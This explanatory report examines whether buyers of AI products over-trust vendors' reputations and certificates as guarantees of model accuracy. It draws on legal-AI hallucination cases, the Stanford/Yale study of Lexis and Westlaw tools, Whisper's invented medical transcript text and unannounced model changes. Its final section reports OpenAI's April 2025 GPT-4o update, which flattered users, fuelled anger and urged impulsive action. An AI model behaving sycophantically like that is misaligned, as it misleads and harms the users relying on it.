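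Zeltser's greater concern is who earns money from the certificate. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares this arrangement with that of credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that claims against certified agents would cost AIUC money, so it has a reason to be strict. That reason is strongest for failures that lead to insurance claims, and the damage to Marta's reputation with her manager probably wouldn't lead to one.

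AIUC's help with repairs is a further problem because it may compromise AIUC's objectivity as a tester. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls under review. According to Schellman's own description of AIUC-1, AIUC helps vendors with technical fixes and then tests the result. Schellman audits vendors without advising them, but it does not run those technical tests.

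### Government plans

US government plans for outside assessment focus on model developers. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord that calls for developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators check whether the controls work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that all six have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits.

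Desai objects that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells this kind of work and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these details. Microsoft hasn't signed it, so although an audit under the accord might cover OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety controls, a Copilot buyer gets no audit under it of what Microsoft builds around their models.

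California's lawmakers passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, according to Stan's article on the bill. Certification could help a buyer judge an assessor's competence, but the buyer would still need to know which product the assessor examined. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the people their products affect. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

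### When buyers over-read the new badge

A certificate for an AI product could itself lead to assurance laundering. Desai warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and vendors' publicity could encourage this mistake. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that AIUC-1 certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. A customer could easily take that to mean that the agents will read its clients' accounts correctly. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine, a maker of financial software, said in November that it was the first company in its category to earn the certificate.

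Financial auditors have long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public, who believe an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. They propose that each AI audit state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, if Tallyhouse's certificate covered the Corvus 3 release of 14 August, it would lapse when Tallyhouse moved to a newer release.

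Until certificates work that way, the buyer has to check. Zeltser advises asking which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and requesting the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. If Tallyhouse's answers show that the audit covered the product on offer, Marta's employer could reasonably rely on the certificate for resistance to hostile prompts and spend its ten hours of testing on duplicate receipts.

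## Whether buyers carry trust in the vendor over to the model

The charge of assurance laundering assumes that buyers treat the vendor's reputation or certificates as covering the model. The best evidence would show what organisations believe about an AI feature when they buy it, and whether they would believe the same if an unknown company sold it. Surveys of consumers and firms offer only indirect evidence of this. The explanations lawyers had to give for faulty court filings are more direct, but those lawyers had reasons to shift the blame.

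### Trust transfer among consumers

*Trust transfer* is the tendency to trust an unknown thing because of its link to a trusted one. A traveller who trusts an airline may book the hotel it recommends without reading any reviews. Doing so is sensible if the airline inspects the hotels, but a mistake if it recommends whichever hotel pays it the most.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Of those who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms. The figure for Gemini was 60%. Zou, who works for the company Profound, thinks both probably benefit from the fame of OpenAI and Google. Trust in Claude was more closely tied to use, with 41% of the non-users who knew of it putting it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users. The survey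 cannot show whether using Claude makes people trust it or people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

These are rankings, so a person who distrusts every assistant could still have put ChatGPT third. Respondents knew about six of the eight platforms on average, and anyone who picked three of six at random would include a given platform half of the time, so 54% is a weak sign of trust. Only 35 to 37% of each major platform's users said they trusted AI in general.

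Copilot is the most relevant product in the survey because Microsoft sells it under its own name but builds it largely on other companies' models. Among people who ranked both products, 61% put ChatGPT above Copilot, and 57% put Gemini above it. Copilot should have done better if Microsoft's reputation carried over strongly. Some trust may still have transferred, since the same assistant might have ranked even lower without Microsoft's name. But the rankings suggest that a famous vendor cannot count on more trust than the company whose model it uses.

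Consumer evidence is indirect. Zou's respondents were judging assistants for their own use, while a company can have a security team, lawyers and a contract. Zou also presents trust mainly as a belief that a provider will handle sensitive information responsibly, which is different from believing that its answers are right. The survey did not ask about a model inside another company's product. Still, the people who approve software at work also use assistants at home, and they may bring the same habits to work.

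### Firms that only partly understand their AI

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than models they had built themselves. Third parties supplied about a third of the AI uses that firms reported.

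The survey did not establish what these firms relied on in place of a full understanding of the model. The vendor's reputation is an obvious possibility, but some firms may have tested the product on their own data, which requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings. A firm that admits to a partial understanding may also be more careful than one that claims a complete understanding. The figures therefore show that many firms could have mistakenly carried their trust in the vendor over to the model, but not whether they did. They also date from 2024, before many of the AI features now in business software existed.

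Corporate Compliance Insights describes buyers who collect a SOC 2 report without studying it. They seem to be a better example of buyers who carry trust in the vendor over to the model, but they may have formed no view of the model.

### Lawyers who blamed the tool

Lawyers provide more direct evidence because a judge may order them to explain how a nonexistent case got into a filing. Many of these errors are *hallucinations*, false statements or invented sources that a model presents as real. Some of the lawyers had used AI tools from Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, or from LexisNexis. Both companies earned their reputations by publishing real cases long before they sold AI. Their AI products have relied on other companies' models. For example, the start-up Casetext built CoCounsel on OpenAI's GPT-4 before Thomson Reuters bought the company in 2023.

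Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar who keeps a database of court cases involving AI errors, quotes two explanations in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). One filing described the plaintiff's reliance on Lexis+ AI as "grounded in the platform's reputation and its explicit assurance of citation accuracy" and cited LexisNexis's marketing. The court fined the lawyer $3,500 and ordered them to inform the bar. In the other case, a lawyer described hesitating to use AI after hearing horror stories about invented cases. Eve, a company that sells AI software to law firms, then gave the firm several presentations and said in training sessions that it had safeguards to minimise hallucinations.

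Charlotin names neither case, and the two explanations support the charge of assurance laundering to different degrees. The Lexis filing gives both an explicit promise about citations and the platform's reputation as reasons for trust. Relying on the promise is not assurance laundering, because the promise was about the product's answers, and the lawyer may simply have believed an advertisement. Relying on the reputation does support the charge, because LexisNexis earned it by supplying real documents, and that record did not cover what a language model would write about them. The Eve lawyer relied on what the vendor said about its AI, so that case is mostly about the vendor's sales claims.

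A third lawyer, from Washington, DC, had used Westlaw for twenty years before trying Protégé, LexisNexis's AI assistant. In a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, the lawyer reported never having had a problem with Protégé, and admitted to ignoring LexisNexis's warning and not checking the citations. This trust came from using the feature, as with Claude in Zou's survey. But the lack of problems was weak evidence that Protégé was reliable, because a lawyer who doesn't check citations will miss most of the false ones. The lawyer also ran the brief through two editing programs, so it is unclear which tool introduced the errors.

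### *United States v. Farris*

The federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, 2026) identifies the tool more clearly. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing part of John Farris's sentence for drug offences. The judges write that they became suspicious when they saw that the file containing the main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The sources cited were all real, but the judges found three quotations that did not appear in them. The brief also misstated two earlier decisions, and claimed that the court had reversed a heavier sentence that it had in fact upheld.

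Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel to create a first draft, and that AI had invented the quotations. He then worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking it. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred his conduct for possible discipline.

The judges in *Farris* did not find that Westlaw's name had misled the lawyer, Howe. He said that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, but not that he had trusted it because it came from Westlaw. The judges did think a trusted name could mislead lawyers, since they warned them to learn how AI tools can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

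### Explanations that fell apart

A lawyer facing a fine has an obvious reason to blame a respected supplier, and several such explanations have collapsed:

- In the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Nora v. M & A Transport, Inc* (2025), a lawyer blamed Westlaw Precision for invented citations. When the judge asked for her research history, the citations were not in it. Another lawyer at her firm had emailed them to her. Under oath, she said she had "assumed" they came from Westlaw and agreed that they had not. The judge fined her $1,000, partly for misrepresenting where they came from.
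- A Texas lawyer first blamed his reliance on a Westlaw tool and later traced the errors to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* (2025).
- In a New York case covered in Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, the court found no evidence at all for a claim that LexisNexis had produced the fake citations. It fined the lawyer $2,500.

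The Lexis+ AI explanation may still be true, but these cases are a reason to see the research history before believing it. The Washington lawyer's account is somewhat more credible because it includes the embarrassing detail of the ignored warning.

Case counts don't settle whether buyers carry trust in the vendor over to the model either. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of them. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's tools in six, LexisNexis's in three and CoCounsel, listed separately, in one. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reports that most faulty filings involved mainstream chatbots. Many lawyers evidently fail to check AI output even when the tool doesn't come from a trusted legal publisher.

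But the number of faulty filings depends on how often people use a tool, how often it makes mistakes and how often users miss them. Suppose lawyers write 10,000 briefs with a general chatbot and 10,000 with a legal tool:

| | General chatbot | Legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs with a false citation | 1,000 (10%) | 200 (2%) |
| Share of these that the lawyer fails to catch | 20% | 50% |
| Faulty briefs filed | 200 | 100 |

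In this invented example, the legal tool leads to half as many faulty filings even though its users are much worse at catching errors. Trust transfer could therefore be common among its users without showing up in Pfefferkorn's count.

The sample also limits what these cases can show about large buyers. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. In a solo practice, the person who buys the tool may also write and check the brief, while at a bank, different people usually buy the tool, use it and check its output.

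### How vendors softened "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters encouraged lawyers to trust their AI tools because of the reputation of their legal databases. When LexisNexis made Lexis+ AI generally available in the United States in October 2023, it promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, according to LawNext (2023). Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, in an article that also told lawyers to check the sources. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hallucination-Free?* that neither company, nor Casetext, had provided clear evidence for such claims. The researchers also tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and got false answers from both companies' tools.

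In a post dated 3 May 2024, LexisNexis vice-president Serena Wellen promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A copy saved in April 2025 still contained that promise. By January 2026, LexisNexis had changed the post, now titled *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (2024), to describe the citations as "verified and reliable", but had kept the original date. Charlotin found the original wording in the Australian edition. In the British edition, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, LexisNexis promised only that all results have linked citations.

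Other vendors made similar changes, according to Charlotin:

| Product | Early claim | Later marketing |
|---|---|---|
| CoCounsel | It "does not make up facts" (Casetext) | Thomson Reuters says it reduces hallucinations and tells users to verify everything |
| Vincent AI, from vLex | "Safeguarding against hallucination", until mid-2024 | "Trust but verify" |
| CourtAid | "Eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination", December 2023 | The claim does not seem to recur, but the original post is still online |
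| UnlikelyAI | "Hallucination-free", mid-2025 | The company dropped the phrase but still implies the claim |
| Harvey | Little sign of any such promise | The company published a hallucination benchmark in October 2024 |

Charlotin concluded that the main vendors had been more cautious than he expected, although most had still claimed too much. He had expected to find that they promised perfection and then retreated. Even Wellen's original post said that no generative AI tool could be completely accurate and that lawyers should review any citation that lacked a link.

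LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free linked citations" was also narrower than it sounded, because a link can lead to a real case that does not support the answer. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats an example from Magesh and colleagues, who asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and the tool named a real case. A lawyer who took the promise to mean that the answers would be right would be extending it to something it didn't cover, which is much closer to assurance laundering than believing the promise as written.

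The more recent marketing combines warnings with appeals to trust. In May 2025, LexisNexis (2025) described Lexis+ AI as "engineered to prevent those risks", referring to court sanctions and damaged credibility. In August, another LexisNexis post told users to check every linked citation thoroughly before using it in court or in advice to clients. LexisNexis's general counsel argued in Fortune (2026) that lawyers should ask which AI they can trust in a courtroom rather than which is the most capable. Eve says on its website that limiting a research tool to a verified database "precludes" citations of non-existent cases. Even if that is true, it would not prevent invented quotations attributed to real sources, like those in *Farris*.

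Marketing shows what vendors think will persuade buyers, but not whether buyers are persuaded. The change in wording still affects how to interpret a buyer's trust. In 2024 a lawyer could point to an explicit promise about citations. A lawyer who skips the checks today, despite instructions to verify everything, has less of a promise to rely on and may be relying more on the vendor's name.

### Buyers who distrust AI

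Many people are wary of AI, which seems to count against the charge of assurance laundering. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Those whose employers restrict AI used slightly more privacy tools, such as temporary chats. Organisations can be wary too. Copilot's administrators can refuse Claude, and a buyer who switches a feature off until someone has tested it is not laundering assurance.

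But concern doesn't always lead to checking. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant's provider trained models on their conversations. Knowing the policy predicted the use of privacy tools better than worry did. If companies behave similarly, a manager could be uneasy about AI and still approve a feature without asking for an error rate.

Buyers can also distrust AI and still trust a vendor. The lawyer who bought Eve's software was sceptical at first, but the vendor's reassurances overcame that. A general fear of AI might even lead buyers to choose a familiar vendor, such as Microsoft or LexisNexis, because the alternatives seem riskier. A survey that measures only whether managers trust AI would miss this.

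Some buyers restrict AI because they worry about confidentiality, not accuracy. They might forbid staff to paste contracts into ChatGPT but allow the assistant in their contract-management software, because that vendor has signed a data protection agreement. If they also conclude that the assistant's summaries need less checking, they are treating an assurance about confidentiality as evidence of accuracy, despite their strict AI policy.

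### An experiment with software buyers

An experiment could separate the effect of the vendor's name from that of the product's quality. Researchers would recruit people who approve software for their organisations and show them all the same AI assistant, at the same price and with the same 200 sample answers. They would tell half the participants that a well-known vendor made it and the other half that it came from an unfamiliar company. Half of each group would also receive a clean SOC 2 report.

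The participants could read as many sample answers as they liked. They would then estimate how often the assistant is wrong and decide whether to approve it, reject it or ask the vendor for test results. Their behavior would matter more than what they said about trust, because people may know they are supposed to be cautious.

Suppose 60% of people shown the unfamiliar name would ask for test results, but only 45% of those shown the famous one would. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive. They could also use the same 340 people to measure the effect of the SOC 2 report, because half of each group would receive it. Finding 340 people who buy software would probably be the hardest part.

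If the SOC 2 report made people think the answers were more accurate, that would be strong evidence of assurance laundering, since nobody examined the answers for the report. An effect from the famous name would be harder to judge, because buyers may be right to check a well-known vendor's product less if such vendors catch more of the model's mistakes before customers see them.

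## Whether the vendor's layer contains the model's faults

If vendors reliably catch a model's mistakes, buyers who trust them are mostly right to do so. Testing the finished product, ideally alongside the model on its own, would show whether they do. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on language models in legal research, describes law as one of the fields where AI failures are best documented, so it is a good field for such tests.

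In legal research tools, the main part of the vendor's layer is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The program searches the vendor's database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the lawyer's question. A model asked when a court decided an obscure case can then take the year from the case record, instead of relying on its training and possibly inventing a plausible year. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own huge legal databases, so they should be well placed to prevent this kind of error.

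### The Stanford and Yale study

For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three such tools in spring 2024: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also put the same questions to GPT-4 without a legal database.

The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers *preregistered* the questions, meaning they filed them with an outside body before the test, so they could not later pick the ones the tools got wrong. They had already tried one question on a tool, and they reworded a few during the test, but leaving out the reworded ones made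 little difference to the results.

They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Their own example is a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucinated |
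| No | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no source | Incomplete |
| The tool declines to answer | Incomplete |

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. A fourth person then graded 48 of the answers without seeing the earlier grades and gave the same grade to 85.4% of them.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
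| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 on its own hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so the vendors' layers helped. But some of the improvement came from declining to answer. When the two Thomson Reuters products answered, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Declining is still useful, because it is better for a lawyer to lose a minute on an unanswered question than to risk losing a case over a false answer.

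The comparison with GPT-4 does not exactly isolate the effect of the vendor's layer. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to answer questions it would otherwise have declined. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, but Thomson Reuters published few details, so the tool may have used different instructions or a different release.

### The dispute over the Westlaw product

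The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access, so the researchers tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of guides, checklists and templates. According to LawNext, Thomson Reuters objected that nobody should use that product to research primary law (statutes and court decisions) and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for such research.

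The objection had some merit. Ask Practical Law AI had been asked a question that falsely assumed Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, and it had given reasons for her dissent. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which correctly answered that she had not dissented.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, and they ran the questions through it in late May. The tool answered about twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also gave about twice as many hallucinated answers. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool's hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Lexis+ AI. One likely reason is that its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for mistakes.

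Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Thomson Reuters had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the study included types of question Westlaw's customers rarely ask. He also pointed to a notice on the tool's home page that it could be inaccurate.

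Both sets of figures could be right. If one customer question in ten resembles those in the study and the tool answers 42% of these accurately, it would need to get about 95% of the other questions right to reach 90% overall. The researchers wanted to know whether RAG had solved the problem, as some vendors' marketing suggested. They acknowledge that they chose hard questions and were not estimating the error rate in everyday use. But a buyer can't check Dahn's figure without seeing his questions and grades, whereas the researchers released theirs, except for half of the data, which they held back for future tests.

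LexisNexis said its own analysis had found far fewer hallucinations. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers defined hallucination more broadly than the company did, and that a new version released in late April fixed many of the problems. In its published reply, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company said it promised real citations but not perfection.

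Much of this dispute is about what counts as a hallucination. *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, August 2024) proposed the term "errors" instead, because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. The change would help buyers, who also need to know how often a tool misdescribes real cases.

### Faults from the model and faults from the layer

The three products displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare each false answer with its sources and infer the probable causes. The table shows the share of each product's hallucinations that involved each cause. One answer can have several causes.

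| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer relied on a source that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The answer misread or misapplied its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The answer went along with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The first cause lies mostly in the vendor's layer, because the vendor built the search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. The vendor's search had supplied the wrong document, though a more capable model might not have relied on it.

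The third cause is closer to a fault in the model. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents and then misread them. It described a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, as holding the opposite of what the court held. In another answer, it claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. I multiplied the shares in the table by each product's hallucination rate to get a rough estimate of how often each cause mattered. Misreading contributed to hallucinations in about 20 of every 100 answers from Westlaw's tool, but only about five from Lexis+ AI. Failed searches contributed to about seven from Westlaw's tool and eight from Lexis+ AI.

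The second cause can come from either the search or the model. A court decision may no longer be good law, and the passage the search retrieves may not mention this, or the passage may mention it and the model may ignore it. Outsiders could see which documents each tool retrieved but not which passages it gave the model, so they could not tell whether the search or the model was at fault.

A safeguard in the vendor's layer may also have made some errors harder to find. Westlaw marks a decision with a red flag if it is no longer good law on at least one point. The researchers found that the AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag. If so, the filter removed the citation but kept the false statement, leaving a lawyer without a link to the case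 and its red flag.

Links can also mislead. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a real case that no court had overturned. LexisNexis's citation checker correctly gave that case a positive symbol, but the answer relied on the case's discussion of an older decision that was no longer good law. Careful checks that citations exist make such an answer look more convincing.

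### Legal research tools since 2024

The 2024 error rates may not apply to the products LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell now. *Hallucination-Free?* reports that Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study.

The largest independent comparison since then left both companies out. In July 2025 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, tested three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions, one of which it discarded because of a wording mistake. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers, and a group of lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had produced them. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports overall scores of 74 to 78% for the four AI products and 69% for the lawyers.

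The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the legal products scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed very recent information because it searched the open web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. This restriction keeps out unreliable websites, but also new law that the vendor has not added yet.

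ChatGPT's web search is itself a layer around OpenAI's model, and the legal products may have used different models, so this test did not compare one model with and without a vendor's layer. The scores can't be compared with those from 2024, because Vals AI gave partial credit and used different questions.

The market leaders' absence matters more. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in and gave no reason. A third large vendor, vLex, took part and then withdrew, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, which makes vendors more willing to take part but also lets them hide bad results. It also discloses that one or more participants are its customers.

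Thomson Reuters has published results from its own test of CoCounsel Legal (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*). Experienced lawyers reviewed the product's work on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer six hours on average. One task was to read an antitrust complaint, research the possible defences and write a memo to the client. CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes, and the reviewers preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them.

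That is a much harder test than the 2024 questions, and it suggests that the product has improved a great deal. But Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice-president responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, and the company wrote the tasks. He does not say how often the memos contained a false statement or a citation that failed to support its point, which is the figure a buyer would need. He warns that a real case attached to the wrong claim can be more dangerous than an invented one, because everything about it looks credible. Magesh, Surani and colleagues made the same argument two years earlier.

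Users still report this kind of error. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" they describe. The lawyer gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence and getting a reasonable-sounding answer that the cited case did not support. In *Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, CoCounsel had attributed invented quotations to real sources. These examples do not establish how often such errors reach users.

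The evidence on invented citations so far gives little reason to expect that better models will solve the problem without help from vendors. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.1, and the result may not hold for them. A vendor that upgrades to a more capable model should still test whether it invents fewer citations.

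### Whisper in medical software

Whisper is an OpenAI model that turns speech into text. OpenAI published the model's weights, so any vendor can build it into a product. Some vendors use it in software that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes.

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder, through Whisper. Most transcripts were very accurate, but about 1% contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions to be harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent story. Recordings with long pauses produced more invented text, so people who speak haltingly were at greater risk.

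The one per cent rate is for short recordings. If an appointment contained 60 such segments and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Whether that matters depends on how many inventions the vendor's software and the doctor catch.

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, although OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings. One of the two reporters, Hilke Schellmann, was also an author of *Careless Whisper*, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Nabla said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was addressing the problem. It had fine-tuned the model on medical language and required doctors to edit and approve each note.

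These are sensible precautions, and the 1% figure comes from Whisper alone, not from Nabla's product. But Nabla also told the Associated Press that its tool erased the original audio for data safety, so a doctor reviewing a note after a busy morning had only memory to compare it with. Erasing the recording protects the patient's privacy and would count in Nabla's favour in a security audit, but it also removes the best evidence of whether the transcript is right.

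### Explanations that pass through several companies

When an error does get through, its cause is harder to find if many companies contributed to the product. In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), Hopkins, Cen and colleagues modelled networks of companies that build on one another's AI. They found, in theory and in experiments, that explanations passed between companies arrive imperfectly, so companies further down the chain can misunderstand the system. They also found that a base model developer's choices affect the products that others fine-tune from the model.

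An invented example from recruitment shows how true explanations can combine into a false one. A vendor ranks job applicants with two scores that it buys from different suppliers. The "experience" score counts for 60% of the ranking and the "fit" score for 40%. Each supplier uses different information:

| Information about the applicant | Share of the experience score | Share of the fit score | Share of the final ranking |
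|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in employment | 30% | 60% | 42% |
| Years in similar jobs | 50% | – | 30% |
| Interview answers | – | 40% | 16% |
| Training | 20% | – | 12% |

Suppose each company passes on only the most important factor. The vendor tells the employer that the experience score matters most. The supplier of that score says it depends most on years in similar jobs. Both statements are true, but an employer who combines them will wrongly conclude that the ranking depends most on years in similar jobs. It depends most on gaps in employment, which count for 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60%, or 42%.

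Gaps in employment can result from illness, so this ranking could put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. None of the companies could easily trace the problem. Each supplier knows how its own score treats gaps but not how the vendor combines the scores. The vendor knows how it combines them but may not know what they measure. The employer knows whom it rejected but probably not who was disabled. Real systems are harder to trace than this one, because the maker of a language model has no short list of weights to share, even if it wants to. Responsibility can be spread across companies too, as in Workday's account of its software in *Mobley*.

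The employer could still discover the effect by submitting pairs of invented applications that are identical except for a two-year gap and comparing their rankings. If the gap consistently lowered the ranking, the employer would know that something was wrong without seeing how either score was calculated. It would not know which supplier had to fix the problem, and only the vendor could ask both suppliers.

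### What the buyer still has to check

The evidence supports trusting a vendor to prevent some faults more than others. A vendor with a good database can reduce the number of invented cases, because a program can look up whether a case exists. It is much harder for a program to decide whether a case supports the sentence that cites it, and such errors have continued to reach lawyers. A vendor's respected database, on its own, therefore gives a law firm good reason to expect that the cited cases exist, but only weak reason to expect that the software states the law correctly.

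A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean less checking. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, and the general chatbot gets six of them wrong while the legal tool gets two wrong. The legal tool is better, but the lawyer doesn't know which citations are wrong, so she has to check all 30 with either tool. If she needs ten minutes to read each source and compare it with the brief, that takes five hours.

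The vendor can save the lawyer time by showing which answers need attention. LexisNexis did a little of this in 2024 by leaving citations unlinked when it could not match them to its database. A tool that also marked passages only partly supported by their sources would be more useful, provided the vendor published how often the unmarked passages were wrong. Thomson Reuters already distinguishes full from partial support in its internal tests, according to Alexander, so it should be able to produce such a figure.

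## Whether the model changes without the buyer's knowledge

An error rate that a vendor measures in January may no longer be accurate in June. By then, the model's provider may have released a new version, tightened a safety filter or moved the model to other hardware. Any of these changes can make the product behave differently, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

### Six kinds of change

A vendor's program sends the name of a model with every request. If the vendor has pinned a version, this is a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, instead of a general one. Pinning helps with some changes but not others:

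| What happens | What the vendor sees | What the buyer sees | Does pinning help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general name starts to point to a newer release | Perhaps a release note | Nothing, unless the vendor announces it | Yes |
| The provider retires a version | A notice with a deadline | Perhaps a new model name | Only until the deadline |
| The provider alters a safety filter | More refusals, sometimes an announcement | More refusals or weaker answers | No |
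| The provider sends a request to another model | A notice or a different name in the logs, if the provider supplies one | Whatever the vendor passes on | No |
| A server fault spoils some answers | Odd answers, often without an error message | The same odd answers | No |
| Access ends suddenly | Failed requests | A missing feature or a substitute model | No |

Providers do not always offer dated model names. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) used models from several companies in April and May 2026 and found that OpenAI offered dated names while Anthropic and Google did not. An undated name can still refer to a single version, as "Claude Opus 4.7" does, but the vendor then has only the provider's assurance that the model behind the name stays the same.

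### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

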